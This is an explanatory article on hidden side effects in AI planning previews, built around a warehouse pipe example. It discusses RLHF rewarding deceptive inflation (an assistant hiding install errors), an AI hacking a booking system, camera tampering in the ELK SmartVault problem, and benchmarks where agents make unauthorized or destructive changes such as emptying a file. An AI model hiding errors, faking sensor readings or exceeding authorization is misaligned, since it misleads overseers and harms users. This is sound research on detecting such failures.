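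Searching less hard can weaken the effect. If the system picked a plan at random from the highest-scoring tenth instead of taking the top one, the expected score would be about 1.75 and the expected damage 0.88, however many plans it compared. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that several researchers have proposed limiting optimization in similar ways, and it includes a theorem about incomplete objectives in that work.

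### A theorem on incomplete objectives

A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect damage to rise with the score. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U is continuous and increases with each one. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, rules out having more of everything, because C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. It then changes the world step by step, always within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

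If this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The main result adds a condition on the preferences and the resource limit: for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u must be compact. Here this roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns on every attribute, plus some technical conditions, are sufficient. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, then for any u, optimizing any such proxy eventually drives utility to u or below. If the condition fails, there is a proxy that the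 robot can push to its maximum while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for example, that these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, so utility is 18.8, and that no attribute can go below zero. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the proxy keeps rising, but utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are 5. Utility then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero.

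The theorem concerns attributes that the objective leaves out, but it also applies to those a world model leaves out, since a planner can score only what the model predicts. It requires the omitted attributes to compete with the included ones for a limited resource. An intact pipe isn't a resource the planner can use up, though the remaining strength of a floor plate comes closer, because every heavy haul may reduce it. The theorem also describes optimization that continues indefinitely, so it may not apply to a planner that picks one of a few dozen routes, which may stop while utility is still rising.

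Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant, in which case all gains are real if the proxy is suitable. Penalties on a system's impact are meant to approximate keeping these attributes constant. The second is for a person to inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and give the robot a new proxy, built from the attributes that matter most at that point. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. Without the assumption that the robot wastes no resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. In their model, the person sees the actual state, including the attributes that the proxy omits. A reviewer who adjusts the objective after watching previews does not see the actual state, so the guarantee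 does not carry over.

### Plans that pass because of what reviewers cannot see

Reviewers' decisions can influence which plans a system proposes next. Some systems learn from approvals and rejections, and others might submit the next-best plan after each rejection until one passes. Suppose the east route bends a floor plate in full view of the camera, and the west route bends one behind a rack. Reviewers reject the east route and approve the west one. A planner that learns from these decisions will settle on the west route, and the damage will continue where no preview shows it.

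*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behavior and the system trains on a reward inferred from their choices. In the paper's model, evaluators see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and prefer the behavior that seems better under that belief. Standard RLHF then favors the policy that looks best to the evaluators, even if another policy is better.

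Lang and colleagues define two ways this goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes evaluators overestimate its performance more than the truly optimal policy would, so it looks better to them. In overjustification, the policy corrects the evaluators' underestimates in a way that lowers its real performance. They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not among the best-looking, the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

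In one of their examples, an assistant installs software, and evaluators read only the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log has no message about the installation, the evaluators assign probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the assistant never having tried. Suppose that skipping the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because hiding the error makes it harder to fix. The evaluators then value a log with no such message at −6p. With p = 0.1 that is −0.6, compared with −5 for a visible failure, so training rewards hiding errors. This holds whenever p is below 5/6. In small experiments, the learned behavior switched at the predicted threshold.

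Suspicion can also lead to worse plans. In a companion example, when evaluators doubt that a silent log means success, the assistant prints long logs that the evaluators would rather not read. A warehouse planner trained by suspicious reviewers might likewise take a slower route just because the camera covers all of it.

Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluators' limited view. In three of four small test cases, it found the truly best behavior when standard RLHF did not. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because a successful installation looks the same whether or not it used the suppressing command, so the evaluators' feedback isn't enough to infer how much they mind the command.

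The problem disappears if evaluators see everything that matters to them. It also disappears if they know exactly which policy produced the behavior and reason perfectly about its effects, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. If verdicts on previews never change which plans the system proposes, approvals cannot steer it toward hidden damage, but plans with hidden damage still pass.

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gave an everyday example of a hidden harm. A user asks an AI for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user sees a reservation and approves. The same problem arises in the SmartVault thought experiment, where a camera may show a diamond that is gone. Dragan also cited a study in which RLHF raised human ratings while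 actual performance got worse.

She argued that a system that does not know it is acting against people's wishes is less dangerous, because it won't hide what it does and people will have plenty of chances to correct it. Her argument holds for harms that people would notice unless something concealed them, but not for harms that are already out of sight, such as damage to a buried pipe.

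## Side-effect penalties and user questions that depend on the model

Side-effect penalties lower a plan's score for any disturbance to the environment. They are meant to protect whatever the objective leaves out, without a list of forbidden changes. Other methods have the robot ask a person before it changes something. Both rely on the planner's description of the world, so either can fail when that description omits the thing that breaks.

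Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward with a penalty as

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ departs from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They illustrate the weight with two tasks. A robot that has to cross a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. A robot that has to make an omelette must break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the reward for saving a little time but not the reward for making the omelette.

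### Counting the states a plan makes unreachable

Relative reachability is one choice of d. Krakovna and colleagues first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all ways the robot could act. If γ is 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

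d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

Suppose the warehouse state consists of the cart's position (dock or bay) and the pipe's condition (intact or broken), and γ is 1. The robot can move the cart back and forth but cannot repair the pipe. A short route crosses the floor plate and breaks the pipe, and a longer route avoids the plate. The baseline is the state that results if the robot does nothing.

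| State | Reachable if the robot does nothing | Reachable after the short route | Reachable after the longer route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart at dock, pipe intact | yes | no | yes |
| Cart in bay, pipe intact | yes | no | yes |
| Cart at dock, pipe broken | yes | yes | yes |
| Cart in bay, pipe broken | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty d | | 0.5 | 0 |

If a delivery by the short route is worth 10 and one by the longer route is worth 9, any β above 2 makes the planner choose the longer route.

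Without the pipe variable, only two states remain, cart at dock and cart in bay. Both states are reachable after either route, so d is 0 for both routes and the short route scores higher, 10 to 9. Raising β doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. The result is the same if the state includes the pipe but the model wrongly predicts that the plate will hold, since the predicted end state then has an intact pipe.

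A penalty does have one advantage over a preview, because it can account for unlikely side effects. If the model gives the pipe a one-in-fifty chance of breaking, a video of a single sampled future will probably show nothing, but a planner that averages over futures gets an expected penalty of 0.01. That is enough to change the route if β is above 100, but a weight that high would also make the robot very cautious about everything else.

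The baseline has to be predicted too. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds, and some caused new problems. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was what would have happened had the agent never acted, some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both problems. To catch delayed effects, such as a pipe that leaks an hour later, this method also has to predict how the world would develop after the action and after doing nothing.

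Krakovna and colleagues made these predictions with a perfect model of the environment, which a warehouse operator does not have. The exact penalty also compares all pairs of states, and 20 yes-or-no variables give about a million states and over a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest using a set of representative states instead. A broken pipe would then count only if its condition affects how reachable some state in that set is.

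### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reason that spilled paint or a broken machine interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers failed to write down. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize actions that change how well it could pursue them:

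penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be switched off could escape the shutdown without penalty, since escaping increases what it can achieve.

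Suppose the warehouse robot has two auxiliary goals and either haul takes a single step. The first goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the cart is at the dock, and the second gives 1 for each step the pipe is intact. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing nothing is worth 10 for each goal. Both hauls lower the value of the first goal to 9.1, because the cart misses one step at the dock before it can return. The short route also lowers the value of the second goal from 10 to 1. The short route's penalty is 9.9 / 20, or 0.495, compared with 0.9 / 20, or 0.045, for the longer route.

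Without the pipe variable, only the first goal remains and the penalty is 0.9 / 10, or 0.09, for both routes. Drawing more goals at random doesn't help, because a goal defined on states that omit the pipe cannot depend on the pipe.

The method works well in small worlds when the state is complete. Turner and colleagues tested it in five grid worlds, each built around one kind of bad behavior, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. With a perfect model, an agent using the method got the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary agent did so in two. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough.

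### Values learned from real experience

The penalty can also work without a world model. In the model-free version, the agent learns each Qᵢ by trial and error, moving its estimate toward

Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that actually followed and the maximum is over the next action a′. If heavy carts cracked pipes during training and repair crews then closed the aisle, every auxiliary goal that needs the aisle would lose value after a heavy cart crossed a plate. The penalty for crossing would be above zero even though no variable stands for a pipe. This is a real exception to the rule that a penalty misses whatever the model leaves out.

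*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this idea in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns reward for adding gray cells or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned a value function for this reward over the next million steps, then trained on the task with the penalty.

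| Task | Side effects, as a share of those of an agent without the penalty | Reward compared with that agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add gray cells | 28% | higher |
| Add gray cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Add gray cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

These are large reductions for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, though Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments. The green cells were also visible in the agent's view of the board. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can protect something its designers didn't name, but it doesn't show that a penalty can protect something the sensors never record.

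For a buried pipe, the agent would have to learn the values from experience of broken pipes, and Turner and colleagues note that their agent can still make serious mistakes during training. The damage would also have to affect an auxiliary reward, which a slow leak under the floor might not do for months. The learned value would be the same whether the pipe is deep or shallow, because the camera images are the same. If a crack lowers the auxiliary values by 9 and one plate in ten hides a shallow pipe, the estimate for crossing falls by 0.9 at every plate, so the robot becomes more careful even where the pipe is deep enough to be safe.

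The reviewer may not benefit either, because the learned values affect the planner's score while the world model still produces the video. If the robot avoided the plate for good reason, the preview would show an unexplained detour, and a reviewer in a hurry might ask for the shorter route.

Turner and colleagues (2019) speculate that a few auxiliary goals related to the task would also make an agent careful when it sees only part of its surroundings. An agent trained to handle vases, clean and make widgets would later avoid whatever interferes with those activities. In the warehouse, an auxiliary goal might reward normal coolant pressure, as read from a gauge. This would detect a crack, but someone would have to think of the coolant first.

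### Asking which changes are allowed

Another approach, proposed in TurnTrout's 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase*, is to whitelist the changes people accept and penalize all others. The system identifies the objects in a scene and assigns each a probability of being a vase, a crate and so on. It penalizes an action that shifts probability from "vase" to "shards" unless that change is on the whitelist. In 100 random grid worlds, at reasonable levels of sensor noise, an agent with the whitelist completed every level without a side effect, while an ordinary agent broke over 80 vases.

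TurnTrout states the method's assumption that the system's categories describe, directly or indirectly, the vast majority of bad side effects. No list of object types covers every harm. For example, moving a strong magnet over a hard drive erases the data, but the object is still a hard drive. A second version measures distance in a learned latent space instead of changes between categories, and it has to assume that this space captures most of the relevant effects. If a sound pipe and a cracked one have the same latent state, the distance between them is zero. In the warehouse, the categories may still describe the damage indirectly. If the model can tell a flat plate from a bent one, the penalty for bending the plate may also protect the pipe under it.

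Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018 that the robot ask the user. Their method describes the state as a list of features, and the robot is unsure which of them it may change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes the steps. The robot first looks for a plan that changes none of the uncertain features. If it finds one, it carries out that plan without asking. Otherwise it asks about a limited number of features, chosen to minimize its possible regret, and plans again with the answers.

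Suppose a pallet blocks the longer route in the warehouse. If "pipe intact" is among the features, every plan changes a locked feature, so the robot asks whether it may move the pallet or break the pipe. The user will gladly let it move the pallet. If the pipe is not a feature, the route over the plate changes none of the listed features, so the robot takes it without asking, and the user has no reason to think a question was needed.

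The method works well for the features it has, because it limits questions to cases where the answers affect the plan. A later version also detects when every plan would change something forbidden, and then stops the robot. Both versions assume that the robot can observe the side effects.

### What a rich model could show

People who write a planning model by hand usually write the goal too, so the goal tends to cover what the model contains. When the model is learned, the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains. Klassen and colleagues list six ways a goal can be incomplete. The table shows how each applies to the warehouse and whether a preview could reveal the resulting harm.

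| Why the goal is incomplete | In the warehouse | Could a preview reveal the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is right, but the person doesn't realize that the side effect is possible | The manager never thinks about pipes, and the model predicts the crack | Yes |
| The person misunderstands what a term in the model refers to | The manager takes "plate clear" to mean safe to cross, but it means that nothing is standing on the plate | Sometimes, because a video shows the scene itself |
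| The person doesn't know all the terms in the model | The model contains "pipe intact", and the manager doesn't know it | Yes |
| The model has no term for the side effect | There is no pipe in the model | No |
| The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible | The model predicts that the plate will hold | No |
| The person expects the system to apply common sense | The manager assumes that "take the cart to the bay" includes "without breaking anything" | Yes, if the model predicts the crack |

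Klassen and colleagues think that learned models make the first three situations more likely, since someone who had built the model would know its terms and have thought harder about the scene. The fourth becomes more common if more untrained people set goals, or if software turns their spoken instructions into goals. In all four situations, the person lacks information that the model may contain, and a preview can provide it.

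Their Canadian wildlife domain illustrates a side effect that a planner can avoid. A robot truck has to reach a factory, and it leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon live on the same grid and cannot enter an oily square. The goal is only to reach the factory, so a normal planner sends the truck straight there, and the oil cuts off the animals. But the model records whether each square is oily and has rules for how oil spreads and blocks animals, so a planner can find a better plan in which the truck cleans a few squares.

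Klassen and colleagues describe algorithms that minimize one of three quantities:

- the number of facts the plan changes
- the number of goals that become unreachable for the other agents
- the number of goals that become unreachable for other agents who follow particular policies

The first algorithm is the simplest, but it treats all changes as equally bad. Suppose the warehouse model records tire marks on each square of floor. The short route marks 20 squares and cracks one pipe, for 21 changes besides the delivery, while the longer route marks 35 squares. A planner that minimizes changes will crack the pipe. The other two algorithms could avoid this because a cracked pipe keeps people who need the coolant from reaching their goals, but someone has to supply those goals. Klassen and colleagues wrote them by hand and suggest that a system could learn them from data.

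A person can also supply the missing judgment. In slides for a talk on the paper, Klassen and colleagues note that, before the plan runs, automated methods can recognize side effects that the model represents and ask a human which ones are negative. A preview could compare the first and last predicted states and list every change that was not part of the goal. The manager who never thought about pipes would read that the pipe goes from intact to broken. Klassen and colleagues expect this to become more useful if future learned models are general-purpose and have very large vocabularies, meaning they can express many facts. This is the strongest argument for previews, because people would learn about harms they had not thought to ask about.

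The argument depends on which facts the model includes. The wildlife domain is handwritten, and its designers included facts about oil. Without those facts, all three algorithms would let the truck drive straight to the factory, and a preview would show clean ground behind it. Klassen and colleagues recognize this and call for learning methods that capture more of an action's effects than the goal requires. Otherwise, they expect safety methods to be inadequate on learned models. Theirs is a position paper and includes no experiment with a learned model.

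The facts in such a model also have names, unlike most latent states. A reviewer couldn't interpret a list of the latent numbers that changed during a haul until someone connected those numbers to terms that people understand.

### Why the vocabulary stays incomplete

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider gaps inevitable in both handwritten and learned models, however much work and data go into them. They give three reasons why an agent may not know about its side effects in advance. The effects are hard to identify beforehand, the agent may be used somewhere other than where it was tested, and many side effects are bad only because they violate people's preferences, which vary and are hard to encode.

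One of their examples is a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. It drives well by its own measure, because slowing down would take more time. The person knows something the model lacks, which is the opposite of Klassen and colleagues' best case. A preview from that model would show the pedestrians staying dry, so a reviewer would have to remember that cars splash people when they drive through puddles.

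Saisubramanian and colleagues also classify negative side effects by seven properties. The cracked pipe in the warehouse could be classified as follows.

| Property | Possible values | The cracked pipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | significant, but not safety-critical |
| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | irreversible for the robot, though a plumber can repair it |
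| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | avoidable by the longer route |
| Frequency | common or rare | rare overall, common on routes over shallow pipes |
| Stochasticity | deterministic or probabilistic | deterministic if this load always breaks this pipe |
| Observability | full, partial or unobserved | unobserved |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or does not | does not prevent the delivery |

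The last two matter most for previews. A side effect that stops the robot from finishing its task is relatively easy to find, because the task fails. Most research on avoiding side effects deals with those that leave the task intact. But of the ten approaches that Saisubramanian and colleagues summarize, six, including relative reachability, the feature queries and the 2019 version of attainable utility preservation, work only on side effects that the agent can observe. They list the SafeLife version as working whether or not the agent can observe the side effects, but they also write that the attainable-utility methods assume a state representation good enough to calculate the deviations. The SafeLife results don't show whether the method works on side effects the agent can't observe, because the green cells were in view.

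For an agent whose model has too few variables, they describe an approach that does not depend on the model. A person changes the environment so that the agent does less damage, for instance by laying a steel sheet over the plate. This works only if the person knows about the problem. Feedback after execution can also supply the missing knowledge, but only after the harm has happened.

Klassen and colleagues quote the warning that an agent's state may include only the features relevant to its task, and answer that general-purpose models may do better. Both can be true, because a richer model can show a larger share of harms in a preview but would still leave out some that no penalty, query or list of changes could find. It may also leave out more than its breadth suggests, given that Mootz and colleagues' model lost a block in plain view of its camera.

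### Tests of software agents

Recent tests of software agents measure how often the agents cause side effects when they have access to the affected records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorized, and a program compares them with the changes the agent makes. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

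Eleven language models attempted every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one unauthorized change. On ambiguous tasks, agents acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although their instructions told them to ask when a request was unclear. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. That figure drops to 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks, whose goals the program can count as met automatically. Models with similar success differed widely:

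| Model | Runs that met the goal | Runs with an unauthorized change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

The agents made about twice as many unauthorized changes when records depended on each other or when related records were in different tools. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent oversteps if it also comments on the linked internal ticket. The benchmark measures only whether the user authorized a change, so such a comment counts as a violation even if it is harmless or welcome.

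*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures damage more directly, in 150 tasks for coding agents. One original task asks the agent to append one file to another and renumber the lines, using a script that works when run repeatedly. The altered version adds that a second run must not append the same content again. One agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, so the task counted as solved, but the user had not asked the agent to change the source file.

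Four frontier agents solved 95.1% of the tasks on average, but they also caused the harm being tested for in 58.2% of all cases, and solved only 37.0% of the tasks without it. The rate of harmful successes ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues had a program alter tasks until a weaker agent solved one and did damage in the process, kept 1,046 such cases, and selected the 150 that language-model judges rated best. The results therefore show that tasks chosen because a weaker agent caused harm can also lead stronger agents to cause harm, but they don't estimate how often coding agents do so in normal use.

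A preview could show many of these side effects if it listed every file or record the plan would change, including the emptied source file. It would miss that file if it showed only the merged result, or if its model left out effects on files, as Code World Model's execution traces do. The agents in both benchmarks could read the records they changed, so the figures are weak evidence about harms like the cracked pipe, where the system never had the relevant information.

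## Harms the model predicts but the preview does not show

If a preview displays only the merged file, the user won't see that the source file would be emptied, even if the model predicted it. Such an unrendered harm should be easier to fix than an unmodeled one because the system already contains the information, though extracting it can be hard when it is stored as a block of unlabeled numbers. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it internally represents, including what its predicted images do not show.

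*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI does it. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search picks actions whose forecast footage gets a high score from that model. The warehouse planner and its preview work in much the same way.

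People can follow some of the action sequences, but many are too complicated. One of those may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve the plan and lose the real diamond.

Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might fool all the cameras, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

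Christiano and colleagues' alternative starts from the observation that the predictor seems to "know" about the tampering. It correctly predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond through a complicated series of events in which the real one left the room, and it could hardly have done that without representing the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact and lowers the model's loss by doing so.

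### Two reporters that agree in training

To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a module that reads the predictor's internal state z and answers plain-language questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The obvious way to train it is to have a weak AI operate the vault while people watch the footage and label only the cases in which they are sure of the answer. The hope is that the reporter will also answer truthfully when people can't tell what happened.

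Two very different reporters do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the diamond in z and puts its location into human terms. If z stores what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks for the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses z only to recover the footage, and then works out what a person who saw that footage would believe:

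direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(o, a, V)

Here o is the footage so far, a is the action sequence, and V is the predicted footage. The table shows how the two reporters would answer in four invented cases.

| Case | Where the diamond ends up | Direct translator: is it in the vault? | Human simulator: is it in the vault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: the doors stay locked | in the vault | yes | yes |
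| Training: a robber takes it on camera | in the robber's bag | no | no |
| Training: a robber clumsily holds a photo of it up to the lens | in the robber's bag | no | no |
| Later: the plan swaps it for a fake that no viewer could detect | in the robber's bag | no | yes |

The two reporters' answers differ only in the last case, which nobody can label reliably. Adding more cases like the first three doesn't help, because the loss is the same for both reporters. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of solution the training process happens to favor.

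Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator over the translator. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 training cases, the simulator reproduces their mistakes, while the translator gives 10 answers that count as wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and using AI critics to point out people's possible mistakes. They consider labeling mistakes more tractable than the problem that even perfect labels would not separate the two reporters.

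A human simulator doesn't help the reviewer of a preview, because it gives the answers the reviewer would have reached from the video alone.

### Strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal.

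Some proposals improve the labels. For example, a human operator could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that the viewers don't check. The viewers will see nothing wrong, but the operator will label the diamond as gone, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates the viewers. The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all hundred flaws. It makes a mistake on these labels only when the predictor has missed the trick, and a direct translator would then make the same mistake, so the labels don't favor the translator. If a later plan exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter that imitates the thorough viewer will report that the diamond is safe.

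To help people label harder cases, AI assistants could first teach them more about the world. This fails if training a predictor acquires knowledge more efficiently than human science does. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future model that predicts how proteins fold, and suggest that training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute.

Other proposals keep the labels unchanged and penalize the human simulator for how it works. One is to prefer the simpler reporter, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor does. If the predictor describes the room atom by atom, the definition of a person may be very long, while the human simulator stays the same size.

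A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues find it more promising. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to make its own. If the training cases required hard enough inferences, honest translation might take the least computing time. They can't rule out building such a dataset.

Comparing answers across cases could also expose the simulator. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations, but people can see it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people can see it is probably imitating them. This comparison would fail if the reporter learned to keep its answers consistent under every check that people can apply. It is not obvious that this would be easier than answering honestly, and Christiano and colleagues call their own argument here "very far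 from watertight".

ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more variable. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while a translator's answer can change with the hidden facts. But a bad reporter can use z as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. In the warehouse, such a reporter would report a cracked pipe after some hauls and an intact one after others, regardless of the pipe's actual condition.

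These counterexamples show only that each proposal could fail. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training on easy questions might produce an honest reporter in practice. But they want a method that works however the predictor reasons, because they fear that a method tested only on weaker systems may break down too quickly to repair. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

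### What a perfect reporter would leave out

Suppose that someone solves ELK completely. The reporter still answers from z, so it can remove unrendered harms but not unmodeled ones.

A preview can omit a harm whether or not the model predicts it, as two models of the same warehouse show. The gauge model receives the ceiling camera's images and readings from a strain gauge on the coolant pipe. Its latent state encodes the strain, and its rollout predicts that the strain will exceed the pipe's limit when the cart crosses the plate. The camera model receives only the images, and nothing in its latent state varies with the strain. Both systems use a decoder that draws the scene as the ceiling camera would see it, and both videos show the cart arriving safely in the bay.

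If the reviewer asks whether the pipe will crack, a direct translator attached to the gauge model answers yes. The camera model contains no information about the pipe, so a translator attached to it can at best say so or give a general estimate for floor plates of this kind. If it was trained to answer yes or no, it may well say no, and this would not violate the goal of ELK. Christiano and colleagues ask that a model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another, and nothing in the camera model supports a better answer.

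A reviewer can therefore get a report of "no damage" for three reasons. The pipe may be safe, the reporter may be a human simulator that omits damage the gauge model predicts, or the reporter may be honest but the model may not include the pipe.

The example of 1,000 plans shows how much it matters which of these is common. Its reviewers approved 37 harmful plans, and the preview omitted the harm in 30 of them. Suppose the latent states contain some of those 30 harms, and reviewers ask a perfect reporter about every kind of harm and believe its answers. They would then catch the harms in the latent states, as well as the seven they overlooked in the videos.

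| Harms missing from previews but present in the latent states | Plans approved | Harmful plans among them | Rate of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 30 | 930 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10 of 30 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 20 of 30 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 30 of 30 | 900 | 0 | 0% |

The SmartVault story makes the bottom row look more likely for accidents than it is. In that story, the footage looks normal only because something made it look normal, so the predictor needs to represent the fake to forecast the footage. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about people who have been replaced by moving pictures of themselves. The footage looks right only because someone worked to make it look right. The cracked pipe needs no disguise, so the camera model can forecast every frame correctly without representing the crack. The argument that the predictor must represent the harm is therefore strong for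 staged footage but weak for a side effect that simply happens out of view.

The reviewer also has to ask the right question. In the SmartVault, "Is the camera showing what is really happening?" would expose every plan that stages the footage. In the warehouse, the correct answer to that question is yes, even from the gauge model, because the video of the aisle is accurate, so the reviewer would have to ask about damage. Christiano and colleagues also deliberately limit ELK to questions that people already understand. They would accept "chance" as the explanation for an event whose real causes lie outside human concepts, so a reporter that meets their standard could still fail to report a harm of that kind.

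### Testing whether the latent state contains the harm

Labeled examples can distinguish the gauge model from the camera model. The test uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal numbers. Testers collect hauls for which they know whether the pipe was damaged, run the world model on each haul's starting images and actions, and save the predicted latent states. They train the probe to predict damage on some of the hauls and test it on the rest. They train and test a second classifier the same way on the preview frames. Comparing the two classifiers' results shows where the harm disappears.

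| Classifier on latent states | Classifier on preview frames | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| finds the harm | finds the harm | the preview shows it, and reviewers overlook it |
| finds the harm | does not find it | the harm is unrendered |
| does not find it | does not find it | the harm is unmodeled, or both classifiers are too weak |
| does not find it | finds the harm | the probe is too weak, because the decoder draws the frames from the latent states |

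The probe has to read predicted states, not the states the encoder computes from images taken after the haul. Otherwise the test would miss a prediction gap like the one in the rice experiment.

A successful probe can mislead if it learned about the building from its labels. Suppose the pipe runs under plate 7. The camera model's latent state contains the cart's position, so a probe trained on labeled hauls can learn that crossing plate 7 leads to a crack. It would then predict the damage very well, although the model has no information about pipes. Testing the probe on plates outside its training data would reveal this. The probe on the gauge model should still work there if those plates have gauges, while the probe on the camera model should do no better than guessing.

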